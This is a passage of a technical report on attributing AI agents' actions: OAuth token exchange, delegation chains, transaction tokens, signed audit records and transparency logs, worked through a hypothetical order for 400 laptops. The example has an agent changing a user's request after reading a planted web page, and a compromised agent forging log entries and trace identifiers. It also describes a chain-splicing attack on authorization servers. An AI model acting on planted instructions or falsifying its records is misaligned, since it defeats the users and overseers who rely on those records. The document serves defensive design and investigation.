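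With delegation, the token identifies both Alice and the agent that acts for her. Kasselman and colleagues use two ordinary claims, `sub` for the user and `client_id` for the agent. That works for one agent acting for one user, but it leaves no place for a second agent. If S obtained the token, it would record only S or only A1, depending on whose identifier S used.

### Token exchange

The standard by Jones and colleagues, also known as RFC 8693, provides a way to record more than one agent. A program gives the authorization server a token it already has and gets back a new one for a different service. For S, the exchange could go like this:

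1. A1 has a token that names Alice as the subject and A1 as the actor. It passes this token to S along with the task.
2. S sends the authorization server two tokens. The `subject_token` is the one from A1, which identifies the person S is working for. The `actor_token` is S's own and identifies S. S also says that it wants to create orders at the order service.
3. The authorization server checks both tokens and its own policy. The subject token may contain a `may_act` claim, which names a party that is allowed to act for Alice.
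4. The server issues a new token that adds S to the chain.

After decoding, the token that S presents to the order service might contain:

```
{ "iss": "https://auth.company.example",
  "aud": "https://orders.supplier.example",
  "sub": "alice@company.example",
  "scope": "orders:create",
  "iat": 1796177520,
  "exp": 1796177820,
  "jti": "b41e07",
  "cnf": { "jkt": "Xw3n…" },
  "act": {
    "sub": "spiffe://company.example/purchasing-agent/s",
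    "act": {
      "sub": "spiffe://company.example/purchasing-agent/a1" } } }
```

The outermost `act` claim identifies the current actor, S, and the one nested inside it identifies the earlier actor, A1. This order is easy to misread because the names appear as Alice, S, A1, while authority passed from Alice to A1 and then to S. The `cnf` claim binds the token to S's key. RFC 8693 allows this binding but doesn't require it.

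The chain identifies agents only as specifically as their names do. If A1, A2 and S all run as `purchasing-agent`, the token will record that `purchasing-agent` acted for `purchasing-agent`. The standard also doesn't specify how to handle one agent exchanging a token twice, so a repeated name could mean two copies of the agent or one copy that made two exchanges.

S may get a token with no delegation chain, because the `actor_token` is optional and, even when S supplies one, the authorization server decides whether to include the actor. An investigator who finds a token with no `act` claim therefore can't conclude that Alice placed the order herself.

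### What the order service can check

The order service can verify the authorization server's signature, which covers all the claims, including the nested ones. Because this token is bound to S's key, the service can also require the sender to prove that they can use that key. If both checks succeed, they show that someone who could use S's key sent the request, and that the company's authorization server described the chain as Alice, A1, S.

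The token doesn't prove that A1 took part. Neither A1 nor Alice has signed anything in it, and it doesn't contain A1's key. The whole delegation chain is a statement by the authorization server, so a faulty or compromised server could write any names into it and the signature would still be valid.

Errors in the inner part of the chain are also unlikely to be noticed in normal operation. Jones and colleagues call earlier actors "informational only" and forbid services to use them in access decisions. If the server wrote A2 where it should have written A1, the order would still go through, and the error might go unnoticed until an investigation.

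Chiradeep (2026), on the OAuth group's mailing list, describes delegation chain splicing, a way to get an honest server to produce a false chain. Suppose an attacker controls A1, which holds Alice's token, and has also obtained an identity token for the company's invoicing agent. The attacker submits both together. Each is genuine, so a server that checks them separately may issue a token in which the invoicing agent acts for Alice, although she never gave it any work. The order would then appear under the invoicing agent's name.

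Chiradeep proposes that the server should accept the pair only if

audience of the subject token = subject of the actor token

Alice's token was meant for A1, so the check would stop it from working with the invoicing agent's token. But the check can also reject a legitimate request if Alice's token is addressed to `purchasing-agent` and the actor token identifies the individual copy A1. To match the two, the server needs a record of which copies belong to which agent. An attacker could also get around the check by first asking the server for a version of Alice's token addressed to the invoicing agent. To prevent that, the server has to check whether A1 may pass Alice's authority on.

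Lombardo replied that each authorization server has to weigh such risks for itself, partly because agents choose their helpers as they go and nobody can list them in advance. Lombardo agreed that the security guidance needs more detail and that a standard for actor chains "needs to happen", but in a separate document. Chiradeep answered that implementers can't weigh a risk they have never heard of, and that no mainstream authorization server seems to check the integrity of the chain. Chiradeep's narrower request, that the guidance name the attack, seems hard to refuse because it would take very little work.

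### Cryptographic actor chains

Several 2026 drafts propose ways to rely less on whichever server issued the last token. In *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out that RFC 8693 allows nested actors but has no common rules for building, extending, preserving or checking a chain over several exchanges. They define a declared chain, in which the authorization server vouches for the sequence much as it does now, and a verified chain, in which each actor also signs a step proof with its own key.

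In simplified form, a verified chain for the 02:13 order would contain:

*p*₁ = Sign(A1's key, {chain identifier, A1, next recipient: S})

*c*₁ = Hash(*p*₁)

*p*₂ = Sign(S's key, {chain identifier, S, next recipient: order service})

*c*₂ = Hash(*c*₁ ‖ *p*₂)

The token carries the running value, here *c*₂. If someone later replaced A1's step with one from A2, *c*₁ would change, and so would *c*₂. The authorization server can no longer invent A1's part on its own, because it doesn't have A1's key. The chain identifier stays the same throughout, so investigators can find all the tokens from one piece of work. RFC 8693 doesn't require the new token to refer to the old one.

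An agent joins the chain only when it makes a further call, so the chain does not record an agent that only receives a token. To fill this gap, the recipient can sign an optional acknowledgment that it accepted responsibility for a particular step. The company can also choose whether outsiders, such as the order service, receive the full chain, a selection of actors or only the current one.

Verified chains have some limits. The token contains only a hash of the step proofs, so somebody has to keep the proofs themselves. Each token shows only one path, so if A1 started five sub-agents, investigators must piece the branches together from several tokens. Prasad and colleagues leave the safety of the request's contents out of scope, so the chain would be equally valid whether the request was for 4 laptops or 400.

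McGuinness has a related family of drafts. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, standardises how different kinds of token represent the actor. A companion draft, *OAuth Actor Receipts* (2026), adds a signed receipt from the issuer that put each actor in the chain, along with the key binding that applied at that step. Another IETF draft has each actor sign its own step. The designs differ in who vouches for A1:

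| Design | Who signs the evidence that A1 took part | Who could forge it |
|---|---|---|
| Nested `act` claims | The server that issued the latest token | That server |
| Actor receipts | The server that added A1 | The server that added A1 |
| Actor proofs and verified chains | A1 | Anyone who can use A1's key |

Receipts add little if one authorization server issued every token, because the same server would sign them all. They are more useful when the chain passes through different organisations' servers. Proofs from the actors are stronger, but only if the verifier can reliably find out which public key is A1's. They also share the problems of proof of possession, so if A2 has a copy of A1's key, it can sign A1's step.

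It is unclear which of these designs will last. Another proposal, *OAuth Chain Delegation* (2026), would add a separate `delegation_chain` claim. The IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026) record that George Fletcher, a participant, had counted 32 drafts about agents and delegation in six months, seven of them on the mechanics. Fletcher wanted something more capable than `sub` and `act.sub`, but wanted the group to agree on the problem first. Agreeing first seems wise, because a supplier can't be expected to check seven kinds of delegation chain.

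### Transaction tokens inside one organisation

Once the order service accepts the order, it may call the supplier's stock, payment and shipping services. If it forwarded S's access token to each of them, any one could leak the token or use it to place another order. In Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman (2026), in *Transaction Tokens*, the order service instead exchanges the access token for a short-lived token that describes this one transaction:

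```
{ "aud": "supplier.example",
  "iat": 1796177586,
  "exp": 1796177706,
  "txn": "c7e05a…",
  "sub": "alice@company.example",
  "req_wl": "order-service.supplier.example",
  "scope": "orders.create",
  "tctx": { "item": "laptop", "quantity": "400" },
  "rctx": { "req_ip": "203.0.113.8" } }
```

The `req_wl` claim identifies the service that requested the token, `tctx` holds the details of the order, and `rctx` holds its circumstances, such as the sender's network address. The internal services all receive the same token. A dishonest shipping service can't change the figure of 400 without invalidating the signature. Investigators can use `txn` to find every internal log entry for the order.

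The supplier's transaction token service signs the token, using order details it gets from the order service. The signature is therefore good evidence of what the supplier's systems processed after 02:13, but not of what S asked for. If a gateway had changed the quantity before the order service requested the token, the token service would have signed the wrong quantity.

The agents are also missing from this example, because the basic format requires a subject and a requesting workload but no actor. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) proposes recording the agent in an `act` claim. Services that don't understand the claim must ignore it, so the agent could be in the token but missing from some logs.

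The company could also use transaction tokens for its own systems, including for scheduled work. Tulshibagwale and colleagues allow a workload to start a transaction on behalf of a user it picks from the information it has, and the statement identifying that user can be unsigned. The token service must authorize the workload first. But if A1 started a job at 02:00 in Alice's name, the token would name Alice in `sub` without showing that she had asked for the job.

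### Identity chaining between organisations

So far the order service has accepted tokens directly from the company's authorization server. Many suppliers would prefer to issue their own. Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues (2026), in *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains*, describe how S can get one:

1. S exchanges its current token at the company's authorization server for an authorization grant, a short-lived JWT addressed to the supplier's authorization server.
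2. S presents the grant to the supplier's server.
3. The supplier's server checks the company's signature and issues its own access token.
4. S sends that token to the order service.

The two servers need to trust each other beforehand, which usually means that the supplier has the company's public keys. Either server may add, change or remove claims. The company might remove A1 and S for privacy, and the supplier might replace `alice@company.example` with its own customer number. The order service's log could then show an order from customer 4471, under a token that the supplier signed, with no mention of an agent. To trace the order to S, investigators need the records of both authorization servers.

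This draft is further along than the others. In August 2026, it was waiting for final editing before publication as a standard, according to its IETF status page.

The Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant, by Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026), covers a common special case in which the supplier's server already trusts the company's identity provider, the system that handles staff logins. The purchasing agent can give that provider evidence of Alice's login and get a grant for the supplier, so she doesn't have to log in again. Model Context Protocol (MCP) has adopted an extension for a similar purpose, which lets a company's administrators control which MCP servers its staff can use. The login evidence shows that Alice authenticated at some point, but not that she asked for laptops.

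### Which steps use bearer tokens

Each exchange produces a new token, and a key binding on one token doesn't automatically carry over to the next. If S uses identity chaining, the steps look like this:

| Step | Credential | Bearer or key-bound |
|---|---|---|
| A1 gives work to S | Token for Alice, with A1 as actor | Either, as the company chooses |
| S contacts the supplier's authorization server | Authorization grant | Bearer in the draft's example, valid for 60 seconds |
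| S calls the order service | The supplier's access token | Bearer in the draft's example, but the supplier can bind it to S's key |
| The order service calls the stock service | Transaction token | Bearer on its own, since the required claims include no key |

Schwenkschuster and colleagues cite the OAuth security guidance on key-bound tokens but acknowledge that bearer tokens are still the most widely deployed. Inside an organisation, a WIMSE proof sent with the transaction token can show which service made each call, while the token itself stays the same throughout.

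A single bearer step can undermine a key-bound token later in the chain. Suppose a thief copies S's grant and presents it to the supplier's authorization server with a new key, all within the grant's 60-second lifetime. If the server doesn't check which client is presenting the grant, it may issue a token bound to the thief's key. The order service then receives a valid proof of possession, and the log entry appears to be stronger evidence than one based on a bearer token, even though the thief sent the request. An investigator who finds a key-bound token at the last step therefore has to check how the sender obtained it.

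*Identity Continuation Assertion for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a draft by McGuinness (2026), would close part of this gap. It proposes a short-lived, key-bound token that carries evidence of the chain into the exchange itself, mainly for services that share an identity provider.

### Judging a stranger's agent

Now suppose the supplier has never dealt with the company. An order arrives from S, which claims to act for A1, which claims to act for Alice, and the only authority for all three names is a server at `company.example`. *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026) separates the problem of getting the company's public keys, which existing infrastructure can solve, from that of finding out whether those keys belong to the real company. Reece concedes that no mechanism removes the second problem. Someone has to link the keys to the company once, for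 instance through a contract or a company register. After that, the company can authenticate new keys by signing them with the old ones.

Even then, the supplier knows only the company, not the agents. It can't tell whether Alice exists or whether S was a separate program. Signatures from each actor wouldn't settle this, since the company controls its agents' keys and could create a key for an agent that never ran. For the supplier, the names in the chain are labels that the company has promised to explain. That is often enough, because the supplier mostly needs to know who will pay, but it isn't if the company blames S and wants to cancel the order on that basis.

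The supplier may also want to know whether S exceeded its authority. Authority should only shrink as it passes along a chain:

authority of S ⊆ authority of A1 ⊆ authority of Alice

The token from RFC 8693 contains only the final scope, so the supplier can't compare that scope with what A1 or Alice had and has to trust that the company's server did. Reece therefore wants future mechanisms to let the recipient check each reduction in scope and confirm that no agent along the way changed the user's identity, both without contacting the company during the request. According to Reece, no widely deployed mechanism offers this for chains that cross organisations.

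A delegation chain does not cover actions taken outside it. If S used Alice's saved login for the supplier's website, the company's delegation records could list every delegation accurately and still contain nothing about the order.

### Separate claims for user, agent, tool and action

It would be convenient to have one token that answered everything: who wanted the order, which agent placed it, which service it went to and what it said. Bu argues that protocols should keep these claims apart, because different parties verify them, they go out of date at different rates, and a failure of each calls for a different response. For the 02:13 order, they might look like this:

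| Claim | Possible evidence | Who can check it | When it goes out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice gave A1 authority to buy laptops | Her recorded approval | The company's authorization server | When she or the company withdraws it |
| S is the agent now acting | S's certificate and a fresh proof from its key | The order service, for the key; the company, for the process | Within minutes or hours |
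| The request went to the real order service | The service's TLS certificate | S | When the connection ends |
| S asked for 400 laptops | A signature that covers the order | The order service, and later an arbitrator | It doesn't, as a record of a past event |

A single token would need one issuer to vouch for all four. The company's authorization server can vouch for Alice's approval, but not for what S ordered a minute after the server issued the token at 02:12. The token would also have a single expiry time for facts that remain true for very different lengths of time. A reader could easily take `sub: alice` in a log to mean that Alice ordered 400 laptops, when it means only that the server issued a token on her behalf. Bu warns against treating permission given before an action as evidence of what happened, or the reverse.

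The objection to using separate pieces of evidence is that they can be mixed up. Splicing works because the server accepts two valid tokens that don't belong together, and a single signed token would not have that weakness. Bu's position allows one credential to carry several claims, as long as the recipient verifies each claim separately.

S could also tie the separate pieces of evidence together by signing the contents of the order and a hash of its access token in one signature. The order service would still check Alice's authority, S's key and the quantity separately, but nobody without S's key could attach the order to a different delegation.

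## Audit logs as evidence

Suppose S signs the contents of the order with its own key, and the order service checks the signature, the token and the delegation chain. The service accepts the order and writes this to its log:

```
02:13  POST /orders  client_id=purchasing-agent  auth=ok
```

In March, an investigator with only this line knows no more than if S had used a shared API key. The service had much better evidence for about a second, then discarded it. The entry `auth=ok` doesn't show whether the service checked a signature or treated the token as a bearer token.

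### What the supplier and the company have to keep

A more useful entry would look something like this:

```
02:13:06  POST /orders  status=201  client_id=purchasing-agent
          token_id=b41e07  key=Xw3n…  cert_serial=91ab47…
          check=http-signature  signed_at=02:13:05
          covered=method,path,authorization,content-digest
          archive=sha-256:e81d…
```

| Item | What an investigator can do with it |
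|---|---|
| Key thumbprint | Find other requests signed with the same key, and look up which process held it |
| Certificate, or its serial number if the issuer keeps a copy | Find out which name the company gave the key, and for how long |
| Signed material, including the order itself | Repeat the signature check and confirm the quantity |
| Token identifier | Find the authorization server's record of who requested the token |
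| Time of arrival and time in the signature | Compare the service's clock with the sender's |
| Type of check and parts covered | Distinguish a verified signature from a bearer token, and see what the signature left out |

The thumbprint can safely go in the ordinary log, while the signed material goes to the restricted archive. The last field in the log entry is a hash of the archived file. If someone later changes the file, its hash will no longer match the one in the log, unless they can change the log too.

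Kasselman and colleagues repeat the standard OAuth advice to log a token's identifier or hash instead of the token itself. The hash is useful when the token is a random string with no identifier. The authorization server can compare it with the hashes of the tokens it issued, but a thief who reads the log can't recover the token from the hash.

The supplier's entry means little without the company's records, because `Xw3n…` is just a string until someone connects it to a process:

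| Record | Who keeps it | What it connects |
|---|---|---|
| Order log | The supplier | The order for 400 laptops to token `b41e07` and key `Xw3n…` |
| Token log | The company's authorization server | Token `b41e07` to S, A1 and Alice |
| Certificate log | The company's SPIRE server | Key `Xw3n…` to the SPIFFE name of S |
| Process log | The company's machine 7 | That name to process 4127, which A1 started |

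Investigators can trace an action only as far as the first missing record. If the supplier keeps its log for a year but the company deletes process logs after 30 days, investigators who start later than that can find a name in the supplier's log but can't identify the process that used it.

### Checking a signature after its certificate has expired

If S's certificate was valid for an hour, ordinary software will reject it in March. This doesn't mean that the signature has gone bad, since the calculation gives the same answer as it did in December. Expiry means that the certificate authority no longer vouches for the link between the key and the name. An investigator wants to know whether it did at 02:13, and can find out as follows:

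1. Verify the archived signature with the public key in the archived certificate, and compare the signed digest with the archived order.
2. Check that the company's certificate authority signed the certificate, using the root key in force that night. Authorities replace their root keys, so someone must have kept the old one.
3. Check that 02:13 falls within the certificate's period of validity.
4. Check a revocation list saved at around that time. There may be no such list for very short-lived certificates, because many operators simply let them expire.

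The time in step 3 is the weak point because the signer wrote it. If someone finds S's old private key in a backup in January, they can sign a new order, date it 2 December at 02:13:05 and pass all four checks. The company could cite that possibility to disown a genuine order.

A timestamp authority, an outside service that signs hashes together with the current time, can rule this out. The supplier sends it a hash of S's signature *s* as soon as the order arrives, and gets back

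*t* = Sign(authority's key, {SHA-256(*s*), 02:13:06})

The timestamping authority never receives the order. Its reply shows that the signature *s* already existed at 02:13:06, while the certificate was valid. RFC 3161, an IETF standard from 2001, defines a protocol for such timestamps. The timestamp sets the latest time at which S's key could have signed. A nonce from the order service sets the earliest time, although an arbitrator would have to trust the supplier about when it issued the nonce.

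The authority's certificate will expire too, usually after some years, so the supplier needs to get a new timestamp over the old one before then. The supplier also has to save the authorization server's public key so that it can still verify the access token after the server changes keys. A busy service can't wait for an outside authority on every request, but it could hash each minute's records together and get one timestamp for all of them.

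### The minimum fields in the Kasselman draft

Kasselman and colleagues require durable, tamper-evident audit logs and set out seven things that audit events must record at a minimum. For the 02:13 order, they might look like this if A1 or A2 had sent it:

| Required field | Example | Whether it separates A1 from A2 |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticated agent identifier | `spiffe://company.example/purchasing-agent` | Only if each copy has its own identifier |
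| User or system that delegated authority, if any | Alice | No, if both copies work for her |
| Resource or tool | Order service | No |
| Action requested and authorization decision | Create order, allowed | No |
| Time and correlation identifier | 02:13:06, `t-88` | Indirectly, if the company recorded which copy was working on `t-88` |
| Condition of the software or level of risk that influenced the decision | Approved release | Not normally, since both run the same release |
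| Revocations or other remedies, and their cause | None | Only if the company had acted against one copy |

The first field is the only one meant to identify the agent, and A1 and A2 may share an identifier. A log can therefore comply with the draft and still not show which copy placed the order. The list does not include a key thumbprint, a certificate or a signature, any of which might have identified the copy.

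"Create order" would also satisfy the action field, even though it omits the quantity. If S placed the order, there are fields for S and Alice but none for A1, which gave S the work. The draft recommends that operators be able to reconstruct the whole chain of a task, including intermediate calls, but the minimum fields don't cover this.

The list has to suit many kinds of deployment, and an agent with a bearer token has no key to record. But requiring the key's thumbprint whenever there is one would be a small addition to the list, and it seems more useful for attribution than most of the seven items already on it.

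### Records from the user, the agent and the service

Kühlewind and Birkholz propose a more ambitious system. They object that ordinary logs record separate events, such as "payment executed", without connecting them to what the user wanted or how authority passed from one agent to another. In one of their examples, a user asks for a cheap flight. The user's agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. Without connected records, the user can't tell which of the three agents was at fault, and so doesn't know whom to ask for a refund.

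Their draft, last revised in September 2026, has four types of record:

- An interaction record contains part of a conversation, such as a prompt, a reply, an approval or a refusal. Messages between agents count too.
- An action record describes a call to a tool or service.
- A delegation record states which agent gave authority to which, for what, and with what limits.
- An authorization transition record describes a change in permissions, such as a first grant, an extra approval or a revocation.

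The transition records are useful because permissions can change while an agent works. If Alice approved orders at 17:43 and her manager withdrew the approval at 22:00, an order at 02:13 was unauthorized, even if an old token still worked. An investigator can put the transitions in order to work out what A1 was allowed to do at any moment.

All the records from one piece of work share a trace identifier, and each refers to the event that led to it. A reader can therefore follow the sequence even if the company's and the supplier's clocks show different times.

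Kühlewind and Birkholz do not trust the agent, because its behaviour is under investigation. A1 can record its own actions, but the order service records the request as it arrived, regardless of what A1 reported. A separate auditing service puts the records into a common form and signs them with its own key. That signature identifies the recorder, not the agent, so one of the draft's proposed work items is a format that keeps the two identities separate.

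The recorder can also run in the same process as the agent. This is simpler, but the two could then collude, so the draft requires another safeguard. In another variant, each agent runs its own record store and sends its records to the store of the agent it is dealing with. Kühlewind and Birkholz concede that this puts more trust in the agents' operators. The other side would at least have a copy that the sender can't quietly change later.

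### Reconstructing the 02:13 order

In the draft's sample format, with invented values, the order service's action record might be:

```
{ "event_id": "act-32",
  "trace_id": "t-88",
  "parent_id": "del-31",
  "timestamp": "2026-12-02T02:13:06Z",
  "type": "action",
  "actor": { "type": "agent", "id": "purchasing-agent/s" },
  "on_behalf_of": { "type": "user", "id": "alice" },
  "action": { "type": "api_call",
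              "target": "order-service",
              "operation": "create_order" },
  "delegation_chain": ["alice", "purchasing-agent/a1",
                       "purchasing-agent/s"],
  "authorization": { "scope": ["orders:create"],
                     "expires_at": "2026-12-02T02:17:00Z" } }
```

A search for `t-88` in the company's records brings up the rest:

| Time | Record | Led to by | Contents |
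|---|---|---|---|
| 17:42 | `int-01`, interaction | | Alice asks A1 for 4 laptops |
| 17:43 | `auth-02`, authorization transition | `int-01` | Alice approves, and A1 gains the permission `orders:create` |
| 02:09 | `act-29`, action | `int-01` | A1 fetches a reseller's web page, recorded as a hash |
| 02:11 | `int-30`, interaction | `act-29` | A1 tells S to order 400 laptops |
| 02:12 | `del-31`, delegation | `int-30` | A1 gives S the permission `orders:create` until 02:17 |
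| 02:13 | `act-32`, action | `del-31` | S creates the order |

The investigator reads upwards from the last row and finds that S placed the order, but A1 had given S the figure of 400. Alice had asked for 4. The number changed between 17:42 and 02:11, and A1 read an outside page in that time. If the company kept the page, the investigator can check it for planted instructions. Stopping only S would have been a mistake, because A1 might have started another sub-agent with the same order.

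This account is only as reliable as the records it is based on. The supplier wrote `act-32`, but most of the other records came from the company, and `int-30` may have come from A1 itself. An attacker who had taken over A1 could have logged a false conversation blaming S. An independent recorder between A1 and S would provide better evidence of what A1 told S.

The sample format also omits details this investigation needs. The action record contains the operation but not the quantity, so it would be the same for 4 laptops and 400. The actor is only a name, so if A1, A2 and S all ran as `purchasing-agent`, the delegation chain would read "alice, purchasing-agent, purchasing-agent". The format has no key thumbprint either, although Kühlewind and Birkholz plan to link each action record to the token that authorized it, and a key-bound token contains a thumbprint. They call their field names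 placeholders, so later drafts may fill these gaps.

One sample token in the draft could mislead an investigator. According to the draft's text, `sub` identifies the user when the user is a person, but the sample has the agent there.

The draft allows the trace identifier in the access token, where the authorization server signs it, or in an HTTP header, where the sender writes it. A compromised A1 could put the trace identifier from a task for Bob in the header, and the order would then appear among Bob's records. A request signature that covers the header would show whose key signed the false identifier, but wouldn't verify that the identifier belongs to the task.

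### Attestation and transparency logs

Attestation is one of two optional mechanisms the draft uses to make records more trustworthy. It supports authenticity by connecting a record to the software and settings that were running when the record was made. The evidence can range from the agent's own signature to hardware evidence. If no hardware evidence is available, the record can include that fact, since an investigator will want to know.

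A transparency log is for existence. It is an append-only list, ideally run by someone outside the dispute, that issues a receipt for each signed record it accepts. The draft builds on SCITT, an IETF architecture for such logs. A common way to make a log append-only is a hash tree. With four records, the log hashes each one and then combines the hashes in pairs:

*h*₁₂ = Hash(*h*₁ ‖ *h*₂)

*h*₃₄ = Hash(*h*₃ ‖ *h*₄)

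root = Hash(*h*₁₂ ‖ *h*₃₄)

The log signs the root. A receipt for the third record contains *h*₄, *h*₁₂ and the signed root. Anyone with the record and its receipt can recompute the root and check that it matches the signed one. Changing a single character of the record would change the root. In a log with a million records, each receipt needs only about 20 hashes.

A receipt from 02:14 prevents the company from later denying that `del-31` existed or claiming that its contents were different. The log needs to contain only a hash of the record, so Alice's conversation doesn't have to be published.

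A dishonest log operator might still show the company one root and the supplier another. Where this is a concern, Kühlewind and Birkholz would register records with several logs and compare them.

If A1 registers a false record at 02:14, the receipt reliably dates the record but doesn't make it true. Someone can also alter a record before it reaches the log. The draft calls for important records to be registered before they leave the system that produced them, or as soon as the network allows, so a long outage would leave more time to alter them. Receipts also can't reveal a record that nobody registered, but links between records can help. If the supplier's `act-32` refers to `del-31` and the company can't produce `del-31`, the investigator knows that something is missing.

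### Cases the architecture does not solve

Kühlewind and Birkholz name three cases that their design does not solve. In the first, a hostile service refuses to record what happened at its boundary. If the supplier kept no record of the 02:13 order, investigators would have only the company's account.

The second is collusion between the operators of all the roles. This seems more plausible when an agent acts inside a single company than when two companies are in a dispute. If A1 deleted the company's own customer database, for example, the company might run the agent, the database, the recorder and the record store. The company then couldn't rewrite an outside transparency log, but it could rewrite everything else, and the log would contain whatever the company had sent it.

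The third is the alignment of the model behind the agent, meaning whether the model pursues what its users want. Records might show that A1 settled on 400 laptops without outside prompting, but they wouldn't show why.

Copied agents are also hard to tell apart. The draft expects each workload to generate its own key, but a copy started from a snapshot doesn't. Every record of the order could then be authentic, registered and consistent with the others, and investigators still wouldn't know which copy it described. To find out, they would need records from the platform that made the copy.

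### The AUDIT proposal at the IETF

The IETF usually explores a new subject in a "birds of a feather" session before it sets up a working group. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) requested such a session in May, aiming to form a group. Birkholz and Pam Dingle of Microsoft supported the request, which listed an expected attendance of about 100.

The first challenge that the proposed charter lists, as quoted in a mailing-list reply by Sweeney (2026), is "difficulty attributing actions to a specific user, agent instance, or delegation context". The group would define record formats and ways to pass audit information between systems, but would leave auditing policies and compliance rules to others.

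Two comments from that month point to weaknesses. In the IETF mailing-list thread *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter* (2026), Thomas Fossati saw considerable overlap with existing groups, including WIMSE and OAuth. The request itself listed six groups with overlapping technology. Sweeney, who is building a product for delegating credentials, objected that many shops where consumers' agents buy things don't use OAuth and recognise a visitor only by a session cookie. Sweeney wanted evidence tied to the contents of each action, whatever kind of login the shop uses. That would also help with the 02:13 order, since the sample action record omits its quantity.

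The IETF declined Kühlewind's request on 6 July, and the document history gives no reason. Overlap is a plausible one, but that is a guess.

A second attempt succeeded, and the session took place at IETF 127 in November. The agenda allowed 90 minutes, barred presentations of draft solutions and gave the longest slot, half an hour, to open discussion of the scope and charter. Speakers covered consumer uses, uses by companies setting up cloud systems, and the auditing of audio and text. The chairs set aside ten minutes near the end for questions to the room, which is normally how the IETF gauges support for a new group. As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public record of the outcome. Until the IETF decides otherwise, the architecture is a draft by two individuals, and services have no obligation to produce the records it describes.

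### What EU law and NIST require

Flanagan suggests that liability may be the most compelling reason to identify an agent, because someone has to pay when an agent exceeds its budget or buys the wrong thing. Official rules on logging relate more to liability than to which copy of the agent acted.

The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and monitor the system in use. Providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. For remote biometric identification, the logs must also include the start and end of each use and identify the people who verified the results. The Act does not require any log to identify the running copy of the software.

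The Act, as passed in 2024, applied most of these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, so the 2026 date may no longer apply. An agent that orders laptops is unlikely to be high-risk anyway, since the listed uses are in areas such as recruitment, credit and policing.

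US federal agencies must use SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, and many companies adopt it. Control AU-10, on non-repudiation, calls for irrefutable evidence that "an individual (or process acting on behalf of an individual)" performed certain actions. The organisation chooses which actions to cover, and NIST's standard selection includes the control only for high-impact systems. Another control, AU-3, requires audit records to identify the people or other entities associated with an event.

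Of these texts, AU-10 comes closest to requiring evidence that identifies an instance, because A1 is a process acting for Alice. But the control does not specify how narrowly the evidence must identify the process. A signature under a key that A1 and A2 share could show that one of Alice's processes placed the order, which arguably satisfies the wording. Records of an ordinary TLS connection would not satisfy it, because the supplier could have written them itself.

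NIST's concept paper on agent identity also asks how agents can log their actions in a tamper-proof way and how to connect those actions to a human's authorization, but it sets no requirements.

Kühlewind and Birkholz also say that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law on corporate accounts, and PSD2, the EU's payment services directive, both require transactions to be attributable, authorized and auditable. An entry that traced the laptops to the company and to Alice's approval might well be enough for an accountant.

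None of these texts expressly requires a record of which running copy acted. A company could keep its order logs for the six months that the AI Act requires for high-risk systems, but delete its certificate and process logs after 30 days. It might then comply with the rules as written and still lose the only records that connect `Xw3n…` to S.

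## What oversight and incident response need

After the 02:13 order, the company must first decide which process to stop, then find out what else that process did and why, and perhaps dispute the supplier's invoice. Some of these tasks need much less evidence than a signed order with a full delegation chain. Stronger evidence is also harder to collect and reveals more about the people agents work for.

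### Stopping the right instance

To stop A1 and leave A2 running, the company has to identify the agent instance, or the sub-agent if S placed the order. This requires a valid credential and exclusivity, but not request binding. If only A1 had the token that arrived at 02:13, A1 is the process to stop, whether it asked for 4 laptops or 400. A separate bearer token for each instance is therefore enough, as long as the company recorded which instance got which token.

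This isn't proof, because A1 could have passed its token to S, but a mistake is easy to correct. If orders keep arriving after the company pauses A1, it can also pause S and A2, then restart whichever turns out to be harmless. If all the copies share one token, the company can still stop the whole deployment. That is probably the right choice for a purchasing agent at two in the morning, but it is harder to justify for an agent that thousands of customers are using.

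Pausing A1 is better than ending its process, because A1's memory may hold the only copy of the conversation that led to the order. Goli (2026), in *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer*, recommends a tested procedure that also revokes the agent's credentials and cancels its queued actions. If A1 has already scheduled another order for 06:00 through another system, that order will go out even after A1 has stopped.

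### Expiry and revocation

Pausing the process doesn't help if a thief has a copy of the token, or if a vendor hosts A1 and the company can't reach the machine. In either case, the company has to get the order service to refuse the credential.

An authorization server can mark a token as revoked, but the order service may never receive that update. ERNW's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) describes this revocation gap in Microsoft's identity system. A service that receives a JWT access token checks the signature and reads the expiry time and permissions from the token itself, without contacting the issuer again. Revocation doesn't change the token, so a revoked token still passes these checks.

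There are three ways to limit the gap:

- The company can issue short-lived tokens and wait for them to expire. Kasselman and colleagues present this as an alternative to explicit revocation.
- The order service can ask the authorization server about the token on every request, which OAuth calls introspection. Revocation then takes effect at once, but no order can go through while the authorization server is down. If the service caches the answers to avoid this, part of the gap returns.
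- The authorization server can notify the order service when it revokes something.

### Shared Signals and CAEP events

The Shared Signals Framework is a standard for such notifications. Tulshibagwale, Cappalli and colleagues (2025), in *OpenID Shared Signals Framework Specification 1.0*, describe how a transmitter, here the company, sends signed events to a receiver, here the supplier. Cappalli and Tulshibagwale (2025), in *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0*, or CAEP, define the events themselves. An event that ends A1's session might look like this:

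```
{ "iss": "https://auth.company.example",
  "aud": "https://orders.supplier.example",
  "jti": "ev-501",
  "iat": 1796178301,
  "txn": "incident-12",
  "sub_id": {
    "format": "complex",
    "application": { "format": "opaque", "id": "purchasing-agent" },
    "session": { "format": "opaque", "id": "a1-0140" } },
  "events": {
    "…/caep/event-type/session-revoked": {
      "event_timestamp": 1796178300 } } }
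```

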